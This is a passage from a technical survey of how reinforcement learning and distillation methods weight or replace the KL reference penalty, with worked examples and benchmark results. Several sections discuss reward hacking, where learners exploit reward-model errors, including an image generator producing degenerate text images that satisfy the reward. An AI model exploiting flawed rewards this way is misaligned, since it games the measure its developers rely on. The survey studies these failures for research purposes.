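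w(s) = exp(−c · D(teacher ‖ auxiliary)),

where c controls how quickly the weight falls. The learner minimizes w times the imitation loss plus 1 − w times the reinforcement learning loss, which corresponds to a penalty weight of w/(1 − w).

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice of four doors. The first needs a long code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one chosen at random each time gives 2, and the other two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. An imitator can only pick among those three doors at random, so its average reward is −0.67. The auxiliary policy gives each of the three a probability of one third, so its divergence from the teacher is ln 3. With c = 4, the imitation weight would fall to 3⁻⁴, or about 0.012.

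In experiments on this kind of task, imitation alone scored −0.59, combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17, reward alone scored 0, and methods based on ADVISOR reached 1. ADVISOR also helped on more conventional tasks. A simulated robot trained with it reached a given point in a realistic home 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 78.2% for a constant mixture. When the robot had to find a named object, ADVISOR had about twice the success rate of reward alone after a tenth of training (22.7% against 11.1%), but finished slightly behind it (29.9% against 31.6%).

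Shenfeld and colleagues found that their version of ADVISOR did no better than pure imitation in Tiger Door. Before the fork, the teacher always walks straight on, so the auxiliary policy copies it easily. The divergence is therefore close to zero and w is close to 1, so the learner imitates the teacher and walks past the turn to the button. At the fork, the divergence rises to ln 2. With c = 4, w drops to 1/16 and the learner trains mostly on reward, but it has already missed the turn. It could learn to go back, but in the corridor the imitation loss would push it toward the fork again.

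ADVISOR's test also can't detect a weak teacher whose behavior is easy to copy. In the two-action example, the auxiliary policy would reproduce the reference's 99%–1% split, so the divergence would be zero and w would be 1. The learner would then train on imitation alone and pick B only 1% of the time. Weihs and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the teacher acts optimally given what it can see. ADVISOR can handle a teacher that becomes erratic, because random actions are hard to copy. When Weihs and colleagues made the teacher act randomly near the goal of a lava maze, ADVISOR-based methods scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning.

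### Less penalty on answers that score well

Reward can set the weight more directly. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, give each sampled output its own penalty weight:

β = β₀ − A

Here A is the output's advantage, or how much its reward exceeds the average for the same prompt. The higher A is, the smaller the penalty for departing from the reference. The method, ADRPO, clips A to keep the weight within a chosen range.

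For language models, β₀ is 0.04 and A is clipped to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the weight lies between 0 and 0.08. GRPO's advantages are usually much larger than 0.04 in magnitude, so the weight is usually either 0 or 0.08. For example, if half the answers to a prompt are right, the right answers have an advantage of 1 and a weight of 0, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −1 and a weight of 0.08.

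The average weight in this example is 0.04, the same as with a constant penalty. It falls as the learner gets more answers right. If nine answers in ten are right, only the wrong one has a penalty, and the average weight is 0.008. But once all the answers to a prompt are equally good, every advantage is zero and every answer gets the full weight β₀ again.

For image generators, ADRPO replaces KL with a squared distance, which makes its effect easy to calculate. The model predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it clearer. Let u be the velocity that leads to a particular sampled image, and v_ref the reference's prediction. The loss for that image is

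A · |v − u|² + (β₀ − A) · |v − v_ref|².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = v_ref + (A/β₀) · (u − v_ref).

With β₀ = 1, an image with an advantage of 0.5 moves the prediction halfway from the reference to the sample, and one with an advantage of −0.5 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. If the weight were a constant 1, the two terms would cancel as the advantage approached −1, and nothing would limit how far a bad image pushed the model.

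Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, object to rules like this in methods that measure the distance from a recent copy of the learner. They point out that steadying the model's response to bad images this way also changes what it learns from good ones. For example, it learns to go only halfway toward an image with an advantage of 0.5. They instead apply the anchor only to bad images, with weight max(−A, 0), and add a separate constant-weight penalty for moving away from the frozen original model. In their experiments, this improved the balance between reward and image quality.

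In the clearest comparison for ADRPO, Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about audio recordings. The model scored 76.0% with the adaptive weight, 74.2% with a constant weight of 0.04, and 68.6% before training. Halving or doubling the clipping range changed the score by at most 0.3 points. Doubling it allows a weight of −0.04 on the best answers, which rewards the model for departing from the reference.

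In image generation, ADRPO scored higher than a method with a constant weight (32.97 against 31.42) and produced more varied images. But the score was also the training reward, and the two methods differed in how they used the reward as well as in the penalty. A small language model trained with ADRPO reached five times the reward of its constant-weight counterpart, but that reward came from a reward model. ADRPO removes the penalty from the highest-scoring outputs, which is risky if some of them score highly because the reward model is wrong.

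ADRPO tests whether the learner's own output was good, but not whether the reference would have given better guidance. A bad answer causes a strong pull on the learner toward the reference, even if the reference is just as likely to produce that answer.

### Distilling only when reward and teacher agree

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use both the reward and the teacher's opinion of each answer. The learner writes an answer, a program checks it, and the method compares the probabilities that the teacher and the learner give to the whole answer. It applies the distillation loss in only two cases:

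- The answer scored above average, and the teacher finds it more likely than the learner does.
- The answer scored average or below, and the teacher finds it less likely than the learner does.

If the learner generates a correct answer whose log-probability is −30 under its own policy and −40 under the teacher's, ordinary distillation would make the learner less likely to solve the problem that way again, so the gate drops the answer. The gate also drops a wrong answer that is more probable under the teacher's policy than under the learner's, because distillation would reinforce the mistake.

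They distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model into one with 1.5 billion parameters, then tested the smaller model on mathematics, coding and instruction following. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the gated learner averaged 46.94, compared with 44.02 for ordinary reverse-KL distillation. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.74 and 50.90. On instruction following, however, the gated learner scored 48.6 with the shorter limit, down from 52.1 before distillation.

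The gate kept about 90% of tokens early in training and about 70% by the end, so the teacher's influence shrank without a schedule. But the reward is used only to select answers, not in the loss, which still pulls the learner toward the teacher's probabilities on the answers that remain. The gate therefore prevents some harmful imitation but gives the learner no direct incentive to surpass the teacher.

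The gate also treats each answer as a whole, even though a correct answer may contain poor steps and an incorrect one may go wrong only near the end.

### Weighting each teacher action by its effect

*When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens by whether they help the current learner succeed. A choice that works well for the teacher can be bad for the learner. Suppose a problem has a hard method, which the teacher completes 90% of the time and the learner 10%, and an easy method, which the learner completes 50% of the time. The learner tries each method half the time, so it succeeds 30% of the time. For this learner, the advantage of starting the hard method is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and that of starting the easy one is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

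If the teacher picks the hard method 90% of the time, ordinary forward-KL distillation gives the two methods weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner moves toward the one it usually fails. Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD) multiplies the teacher's probability by the learner's advantage:

Σ π_teacher(a) · A(a) · ln π(a)

The hard method now has a weight of 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18, and the easy one has 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the learner moves toward the easy method. If the learner later becomes good at the hard method, the advantages change sign and the teacher's preference starts to increase that method's weight.

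Measuring these advantages directly would mean trying each teacher action and letting the learner finish the answer many times. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid this by reusing answers the learner has already written. Let G be an answer's reward minus b, the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. For each token a in the answer, they use

G · [w · ln π(a) − Σ π_teacher(a′) · ln π(a′)], where w = π_teacher(a)/π_old(a).

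The sum runs over all possible tokens a′, and π_old is the policy that generated the answer. Averaging over the tokens that π_old might have chosen shows why this works. The ratio w replaces the learner's probabilities with the teacher's, so the first part becomes Σ π_teacher(a) · (Q(a) − b) · ln π(a), where Q(a) is the expected reward after token a. The second part becomes (V − b) · Σ π_teacher(a) · ln π(a), where V is the expected reward before choosing a token. Subtracting the second part from the first cancels b and leaves the advantage, Q(a) − V.

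The ratio w can be very large. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the learner gives it only 0.01, w is 90, and that token could dominate the update. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore cap w at 4 and limit the teacher's probabilities in the second part to match.

They prove that a small enough step on the exact AOPD objective never lowers the learner's expected reward. The expected advantage after the step is proportional to the average of A² over the teacher's actions, which can't be negative. After a small step of ordinary distillation, it is proportional to the average of A, which can be. In the example, the average of A is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.16, so copying the better problem-solver makes the learner worse. Adding a reward term to ordinary distillation doesn't always prevent this. For any fixed distillation weight, they construct a task in which the teacher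 outperforms the learner but a small step on the combined objective lowers the learner's reward.

In the main experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher for mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter one for coding. The scores are percentages of problems solved on one attempt:

| Training | Open-Thoughts (held-out) | AIME 2024 | HMMT | HumanEval (coding) |
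|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 68.3 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 71.8 | 22.3 | 10.6 | 71.8 |
| Forward-KL distillation | 73.2 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO plus distillation | 72.8 | 25.0 | 12.1 | 71.5 |
| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 15.8 | 74.4 |

AOPD did best on three of these four tests and almost tied for first on HMMT, a mathematics competition. However, the learners trained with AOPD sampled their answers at a different level of randomness than those trained with ordinary distillation, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. In one biology experiment, where the teacher was a copy of the model with access to the solutions, AOPD lowered the score from 36% to 32%, while ordinary distillation raised it to 44%, although that test had only 50 questions.

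Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested how often a teacher's token helps. In each of 512 answers, they found the position where teacher and learner disagreed most, replaced the learner's token with the teacher's top-ranked token, and had the learner complete the answer. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Using these tokens therefore made almost no difference on average, even though the teacher was the stronger model.

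### What the tests cost

TGRL's second learner gives the most direct evidence of whether the teacher helps, but it uses half of all episodes and serves mainly as a comparison. This may be acceptable in a fast simulator. For a large language model, it would mean training a second copy of the model, which none of the language-model methods described here does.

*Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) has the teacher answer each prompt three times. If at least two answers are right, the learner trains on that prompt by distillation alone. Otherwise, it trains on the reward alone. The extra answers raised the average use of the teacher's processors from 9.8% to 78.9%, but training took only slightly longer because most of this work was done when the processors would otherwise have been idle.

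Three answers give only a rough estimate of whether the teacher can solve a prompt. A teacher that solves a prompt 80% of the time passes this test about 90% of the time, and one that solves it 20% of the time still passes about 10% of the time. Measuring the teacher's confidence would take no extra computation, but it is a poor substitute for the test. On coding prompts that the teacher usually failed, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time. The method beat ordinary distillation in all six combinations of model size and subject. But the test measures only whether the teacher can solve the prompt from the start, which doesn't guarantee good guidance partway through the learner's own answer. It also keeps a teacher that is right 80% of the time even when the learner is already right 95% of the time.

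Testing individual actions with new samples takes far more computation. If a teacher's token raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, measuring that difference to within about 1 percentage point takes around 5,000 continuations with the token and 5,000 without it. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) uses a check that needs less computation for tasks with many turns. It substitutes the teacher's response at one point, lets the learner continue for several turns, and keeps the response only if the continuation contains a larger share of tokens that the teacher prefers. Because this check uses the teacher's preferences instead of the final reward, it can't detect when the teacher is wrong.

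AOPD and ADRPO need no extra samples, but their advantage estimates are noisy because a single reward at the end applies to every token in an answer. The errors average out only over many answers. In methods that use a learned value function, the value estimates provide no basis for choosing between actions until the learner has succeeded at something, and the learner most needs the teacher during this period.

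Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, found no consistent benefit from this kind of weighting. A small policy learned visual puzzles and navigation tasks with help from a large vision-language model, which chose the action whenever the small policy was uncertain. The researchers compared copying all of the teacher's actions equally with weighting each one by exp(A/τ), where A is the action's advantage, estimated using a learned value function, and τ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. Across six tasks with three random seeds each, the differences between the two methods were within the variation between seeds. In a grid maze, equal weights averaged 0.18 and advantage weights 0.10. In a card-matching game, the scores were 0.98 and 1.00, respectively.

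The exponential weight is also always positive, so it can make the learner copy a bad action less strongly but, unlike AOPD's weight, can't push the learner away from one. Removing the imitation loss entirely did much more damage. In the card game, the score fell to zero even though the teacher was still choosing actions during training.

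## Replacing the reference during training

Another way to loosen the penalty is to keep its weight fixed and replace the reference with a recent copy of the learner. The penalty then applies only to changes from that copy, so the learner can keep its earlier gains without being penalized for them.

A hard reset copies the learner's network weights into the reference, then keeps the reference fixed until the next reset. A moving average frequently moves the reference a small part of the way toward the learner.

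### Hard resets

Training with hard resets repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the learner on reward minus β times its divergence from the reference.
2. After a set number of steps, or when progress stalls, copy the learner into the reference.
3. Continue training against the new reference.

The divergence is zero immediately after a reset, so the penalty has no effect until the learner's policy changes again. Resets need no extra memory, because any reference penalty already requires a second copy of the model.

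In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) replaced the reference at a fixed interval. The company trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason, using rewards for correct and properly formatted answers and a β of 0.001. Every 400 steps, or 204,800 answers, it replaced the reference with the latest version of the learner. Over 10,400 steps, or 26 intervals, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These figures show that large gains are possible with frequent resets, but they don't show how much the resets contributed.

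In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA reset the reference when they saw signs of trouble, as part of an approach they call prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with a β of only 0.0001. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the learner's updates became smaller. At other times, scores stopped improving while the divergence from the reference suddenly jumped. When they extended their first run without a reset, its score on programming problems from the Codeforces website dropped sharply.

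The first of these symptoms is hard to interpret, because a KL term can dominate the value of the loss without dominating the updates. The experiments used GRPO, whose advantages average to zero for each question, so the value of the reward term stays near zero even when that term is changing the learner a great deal.

After the first run became unstable, they reset the reference and the optimizer together. Resetting the optimizer clears its running averages of past gradients, which affect the size and direction of later updates. They then continued with the same data and settings, and the validation scores began to improve again. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as doubling the number of answers sampled for each question.

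The final model improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, although part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. The restart after the first run is the clearest evidence that resets help, but clearing the optimizer could have restored progress without a new reference.

### What a series of resets adds up to

Call the training between two resets a phase, and suppose the learner reaches the best penalized policy in every phase. Let π₀ be the original reference and π_m the learner after m phases. From the formula for the optimum,

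π₁(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where ∝ means "equal apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". The second phase uses π₁ as its reference, which multiplies in the same factor again:

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a) · exp(r(a)/β) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(2r(a)/β).

The pattern continues by induction. If π_(m−1) ∝ π₀ · exp((m − 1)r/β), then

π_m ∝ π_(m−1) · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(mr/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/m)).

This is the optimum of a single phase with the original reference and a weight of β/m. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) both derive this result for whole answers. Applying the argument backward from the last step extends the result to tasks with many steps.

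In the two-action example, where the better action B earns 0.4 more than A but the reference picks it only 1% of the time, each phase at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4:

| Phases completed | Equivalent weight in one phase | Probability of B | Divergence from the phase's reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
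| 3 | 0.067 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

With a fixed reference and the same weight, the learner would stay at 7% however long it trained. Resetting the reference lets it end up 4.32 nats from the original reference, even though it finishes each phase within 0.42 nats of its current one. Monitoring only the divergence from the current reference would therefore miss most of the change.

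Like a single phase of training, resetting the reference can't introduce an action that the original reference never takes, and it preserves the original's preferences among equally good actions.

In practice, phases usually end before the learner reaches the optimum, so it moves less than the formula implies. In DeepSeek's run, 26 completed phases would be equivalent to a weight of about 0.00004. Even at the original weight of 0.001, if one answer earns 1 more than another, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The penalty therefore hardly limited the accuracy of the ideal policy even without resets, and the resets probably affected the course of training more than the policy it could eventually reach.

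### Are resets only a weaker penalty?

If the β/m result fully described the effect of resets, a smaller weight would work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training language models to summarize Reddit posts. In place of human judges, they used a large existing reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, then trained a smaller reward model on those labels. The smaller model provided the learner's rewards and the larger one evaluated the results, so the researchers could detect when the learner was exploiting the smaller model's errors.

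They tuned β separately for each method and normally reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the larger reward model preferred to a reference summary:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
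| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets greatly improved three of the four models and made almost no difference to the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed reference.

Further tests on the smaller Pythia model suggest that a weaker penalty doesn't explain the gains from resets. None of the fixed weights tested matched the results with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the weight to β/i in phase i gives each phase the same ideal policy as resets would. This did better than a constant weight but not as well as resets.

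Another comparison measured training reward and summary quality separately. One learner had resets and β = 0.3, and the other had a fixed reference and β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the learner with resets had finished six phases, equivalent to a weight of 0.3/6 = 0.05 with a fixed reference. The two learners earned similar rewards from the smaller reward model used in training, as the formula predicts. But the larger reward model, used to judge quality, scored the learner with resets much higher. The formula gives the reward an ideal learner earns, and two real learners can earn the same reward with very different answers.

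### The flat-maximum explanation

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resetting the reference leads the learner to regions where the reward model is more accurate. A flawed reward model may give very high scores to a narrow set of answers and much lower scores to slightly different ones. If true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, such a sharp peak must be an error, while a broad, flat maximum is less likely to be one.

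Long training with noisy gradients tends to move a network toward flatter maxima. In the summarization runs, the gradients grew at the start of each phase as the reward rose quickly, then shrank after the reward leveled off. As they shrank, small random changes to the network lowered the reward less, and the reward model predicted the larger model's preferences among the learner's summaries more accurately. The next phase started from this region, where the reward model was more reliable, with a penalty for leaving it. A β/i schedule keeps pulling the learner toward the original model, so the penalty doesn't hold the learner near the better region it has found.

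If this explanation is right, phases should continue after the reward has stopped rising. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer phases did generally give a better balance between summary quality and divergence. Ackermann and colleagues chose 200 steps per phase because 400 made training too expensive.

The theory behind the explanation is weaker than the experiments. The proof covers continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. It also addresses only sharp errors in the reward. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, for example, the resulting maximum could be both flat and wrong, and resets might make it easier to reach.

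Results on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, were also less favorable to resets. Here GPT-4.1-Nano provided the preferences and judged the final answers:

| Qwen 2.5 model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

One possible reason is that these runs were short. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval.

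Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different starting models and reward models. Resets did better than a fixed reference in the case with the most accurate reward model (42.4% against 38.5%) and worse in the other two (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%). This is some evidence against the explanation that resets help by avoiding the reward model's errors, though three cases are too few to settle the matter.

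Penalizing large gradients directly, with no reference penalty, beat both methods at all three sizes. This supports the idea that flatness matters, but also suggests that resets are an indirect way to get it.

Resets also did little for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Trust Region DPO, a version by Gorbatovski and colleagues, periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. In the summarization experiments, it scored between 1.4 points lower and 1.8 points higher than ordinary DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help less here because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. Gorbatovski and colleagues had a different aim, which was to prevent DPO from making preferred answers less likely along with rejected ones, as it often does.

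### Resetting when the learner has caught up

The right time for a reset depends on whether the reference starts out better than the learner. Zhang trained a "looped" language model, which passes each token through the same layers four times and can make a prediction after each pass. The fourth prediction is usually better than the first, so Zhang built a teacher by continuing the change from the first to the fourth:

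ln π_teacher = 1.5 · ln P₄ − 0.5 · ln P₁ + constant

Here P₁ and P₄ are the predictions of a frozen copy of the model. In earlier work, choosing tokens this way raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.83% to 59.17% without any training. The learner receives a reward for correct answers and a reverse-KL penalty for departing from this teacher.

A frozen teacher stops being useful once the learner matches it, because after that it only holds the learner in place. Rebuilding the teacher after every step instead keeps pushing the learner further from P₁. If the learner fully absorbed each new teacher while P₁ stayed the same, the gap between its final prediction and P₁ would grow by a factor of 1.5 each time. After ten rounds the gap would be about 58 times as large, and the model would have become more and more certain whether or not it was right.

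Zhang therefore checks every five steps and replaces the frozen copy only if the average estimated divergence per token has fallen below 0.02. This rule wouldn't work with an ordinary penalty. A learner that starts as a copy of its reference initially has zero divergence, so the rule would keep replacing the reference before the learner had moved far.

After 100 steps, the learner averaged 64.20% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.32% for training on reward alone. Zhang used only one random seed. Zhang also didn't compare the refreshed teacher with a frozen one, so the improvement may come from having a teacher rather than from refreshing it.

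### Moving averages

A moving-average reference changes gradually. At each update, its network weights become

reference_new = η · reference + (1 − η) · learner,

where η is slightly less than 1. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) got the best results with η = 0.99 and an update every 10 training steps. At that rate, the original model's share of the reference halves about every 690 steps.

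A fixed reference works like a spring, while a moving average works more like drag, because it slows the learner without stopping it. Zhang and Ba's analysis makes this precise for small changes. Follow the network weights in one direction, and suppose the reward pushes the learner by u per step. The penalty pulls it back by k times the lag, which is the distance between learner and reference. The number k combines the learning rate, β, and how strongly this direction affects the policy. If the reference is updated at every step, then

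lag_new = (η − k) · lag + u.

The lag stops changing when it equals u/(1 − η + k). Subtracting the penalty's pull from u gives the learner's speed at that point:

speed = u · (1 − η)/(1 − η + k).

With η = 0.99, the learner keeps moving at half its unpenalized speed when k = 0.01, and at a tenth of its unpenalized speed when k = 0.09. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the speed falls to zero. If the reward no longer pushes the learner (u = 0), the moving reference catches up and the penalty disappears. A moving average therefore doesn't shift the final optimum, unlike a fixed reference.

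The formula also limits how strong the penalty can be. If k is larger than η, the learner overshoots the reference and swings back and forth. If k is larger than 1 + η, the swings grow and training becomes unstable.

Zhang and Ba trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that *Scaling Up RL* started from, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. With a moving average, it scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. Its average over six benchmarks was 52.8%, compared with 50.3%. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was right also rose, so the learner didn't gain accuracy simply by becoming less varied.

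In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions using a search engine. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2% on seven datasets, and a moving-average reference raised this to 34.8%. Calculating the KL divergence exactly for the most likely tokens raised it further to 42.3%. The method's reported 35.6% improvement over GRPO is the relative gain from both changes, and the moving average accounts for only about a third of it.

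WARP, an older method that also uses a moving average as its reference, scored only 10.6% on the same search tasks. It penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens as well as its own, which Zhang and Ba consider unsuitable for long answers. Using a moving reference evidently isn't enough if the penalty is applied poorly.

### Losing the original reference's protection

Both methods gradually remove the restraint that the original reference provided. This helps if the learner has found something better, but it is dangerous if the learner has found a flaw in the reward. Suppose B in the two-action example is a bad action that the reward model overrates. A fixed reference with β = 0.2 would limit the probability of B to 7%, but four phases with resets would raise it to 97%. Each phase adds the same error to the exponent, so a small mistake in the reward can eventually have a large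 effect.

DeepSeek's researchers limited this risk by using their flawed rewards only briefly. The second reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and they added rewards from trained preference models only in the last 400. They had found that longer training on those rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to produce legible text, using a moving-average reference and varying how quickly it followed the learner. When the reference followed quickly, the learner improved sooner, but its divergence from the original model became large and unstable. Its images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but ignored the rest of the prompt.

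A fast average also weakened the training signal in their method. The learner adjusts the ratio of its own probabilities to the reference's to match the rewards, and this ratio carries little information when the two policies are almost identical. They therefore used a slow average as the reference and a separate average to generate training images.

To limit long-term drift, Zhu and colleagues added a second penalty toward the frozen original model. They multiplied its weight by the image's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. This lets the learner move away from low-reward images quickly but restrains it on high-reward images, where it might be exploiting the reward. ADRPO, described in the previous section, does the opposite by removing the penalty from the highest-scoring outputs.

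With both references, accuracy at rendering text rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The score from ImageReward, a separate model that predicts human preferences, stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached an accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81. The methods differ in other ways, so the second penalty may not explain the whole gap. In tests that varied only the weight of the second penalty, a larger weight generally produced better-looking images but slowed learning.

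### Losing exploration

Resets can also make the learner stop exploring. In the earlier example, the learner hasn't tried B and estimates its reward as 0. With a fixed reference and β = 0.2, it still tries B about once in 2,000 attempts throughout training. With resets, each phase makes B about 20 times less likely, so after four phases the rate is one in 16 million, the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.05.

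In *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for automatic control. A controller has to keep a system steady with little control effort, without knowing exactly how the system responds to its actions. It learns how the system responds by adding random variation to its actions, because data collected under a fixed rule could fit several different systems equally well. The policy is a normal distribution around a preferred action, and its variance measures how much the controller explores.

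With a single type of action, replacing the reference with the current policy at every iteration changes the variance v as follows:

1/v_new = 1/v_old + 2S/β

S measures how quickly the cost rises as the action moves away from the best one. Every iteration adds roughly the same amount to 1/v, so after g iterations the variance v has shrunk to about β/(2Sg). The controller gradually stops exploring, even though β never changes.

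Bhole and colleagues prevent this by tempering the reference. They raise the current policy's probability density to a power c below 1, then rescale it so that it is a proper distribution again. For a normal distribution, this keeps the preferred action the same but divides the variance by c. The update becomes

1/v_new = c/v_old + 2S/β,

and the variance settles at (1 − c)β/(2S) instead of shrinking to zero. With c = 0.9, it never falls far below a tenth of β/(2S). Without tempering, it would reach that level after about 10 iterations and keep falling.

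They prove that this lower limit on exploration also holds when the controller has to estimate how the system behaves, provided its updates are small and its data are informative enough. They leave open whether this much exploration produces such data. All their simulations used c = 0.9, so the results don't show how much tempering improves on a plain copy of the current policy.

Tempering also makes the original reference's influence fade faster. After m phases, a fraction cᵐ of the original log-probabilities remains, so with c = 0.9 their influence halves about every 6.6 phases. In the earlier example with two equally good actions, the original nine-to-one preference for B over C would gradually disappear. That may be desirable for a controller, whose cost function already describes everything it should do. A language model relies on its original preferences to write fluent text, so it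 would need another source of them, such as a second penalty toward the original model.

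## Misleading references and biased divergence estimates

When we choose β, we assume that the penalty pulls the learner toward sensible behavior and that β sets the strength of that pull. Either assumption can fail. A reference policy can be very confident in situations where it has no data, and some common sample-based KL estimators produce a pull of the wrong strength or even in the wrong direction.

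### Clones that are overconfident away from their data

Robot policies usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the force to apply at a joint. The reference is often a neural network that gives the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of a normal distribution over actions in each situation. People fit the network to demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which means making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

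Rudner and colleagues found that, on a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance σ₀² was small near the demonstrations and fell to almost zero away from them. Ideally, it would be large there, because the network has no training data for those situations. Maximum likelihood fits the network only to the demonstrated situations, so nothing in training keeps the variance high elsewhere.

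For a learner with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

D(learner ‖ reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The slope of the divergence with respect to μ is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², so the penalty pulls the learner's mean toward the reference's with force β · (μ − μ₀)/σ₀². Suppose the means are 0.5 apart and the learner's standard deviation, σ, is 0.1. If the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, is also 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats and the slope is 50. If σ₀ is 0.01, the divergence is about 1,297 nats and the slope is 5,000. Reducing σ₀ tenfold makes the pull a hundred times stronger, even with the same β and the same gap between the means.

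For example, suppose the reward falls by half the squared distance from the best action. The learner's best mean is then a fraction 1/(1 + β/σ₀²) of the way from μ₀ to that action. With β = 0.01, it goes 99% of the way if σ₀ is 1, 50% if σ₀ is 0.1, and only 1% if σ₀ is 0.01. In an unfamiliar situation, the network's extrapolated μ₀ may be arbitrary, and a learner with a small σ₀ in its penalty ends up copying it.

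No single β fixes this. Dividing β by 100 would cancel the penalty's extra strength in one unfamiliar situation, but it would also make the penalty 100 times weaker near the demonstrations, where the guidance is useful.

### Attempts to repair the clone

To isolate the effect of the variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean function, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance on simulated locomotion tasks. They set the policy's variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 across all states. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the learner's return became unstable, stayed low or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

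They also compared a fixed β with an automatically tuned one and found that tuning wasn't necessary. But they ran this test with the Gaussian-process reference described below, which doesn't have the variance problem, so the result doesn't show whether tuning could compensate for a bad clone.

Setting a minimum variance limits how strongly the reference pulls the learner, but in unfamiliar situations the reference still pulls it toward arbitrary actions, at least as strongly as it does near the demonstrations. The fitted clones in the experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and they still failed. A much higher minimum would also weaken the useful guidance.

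Another option is a Laplace distribution, which gives more probability to actions far from the mean. Its pull grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀², so making the scale ten times smaller makes the pull only ten times stronger. But the network's scale still shrinks in states away from the demonstrations. With this reference, the learner did slightly better than a learner with no demonstrations on one walking task but learned nothing useful on two tasks with a simulated hand.

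Training the clone differently didn't solve the problem either. Rewarding it for randomness or penalizing large network weights left the variance highest near the demonstrations. Averaging several networks prevented the variance collapse in only some regions.

### A Gaussian-process reference

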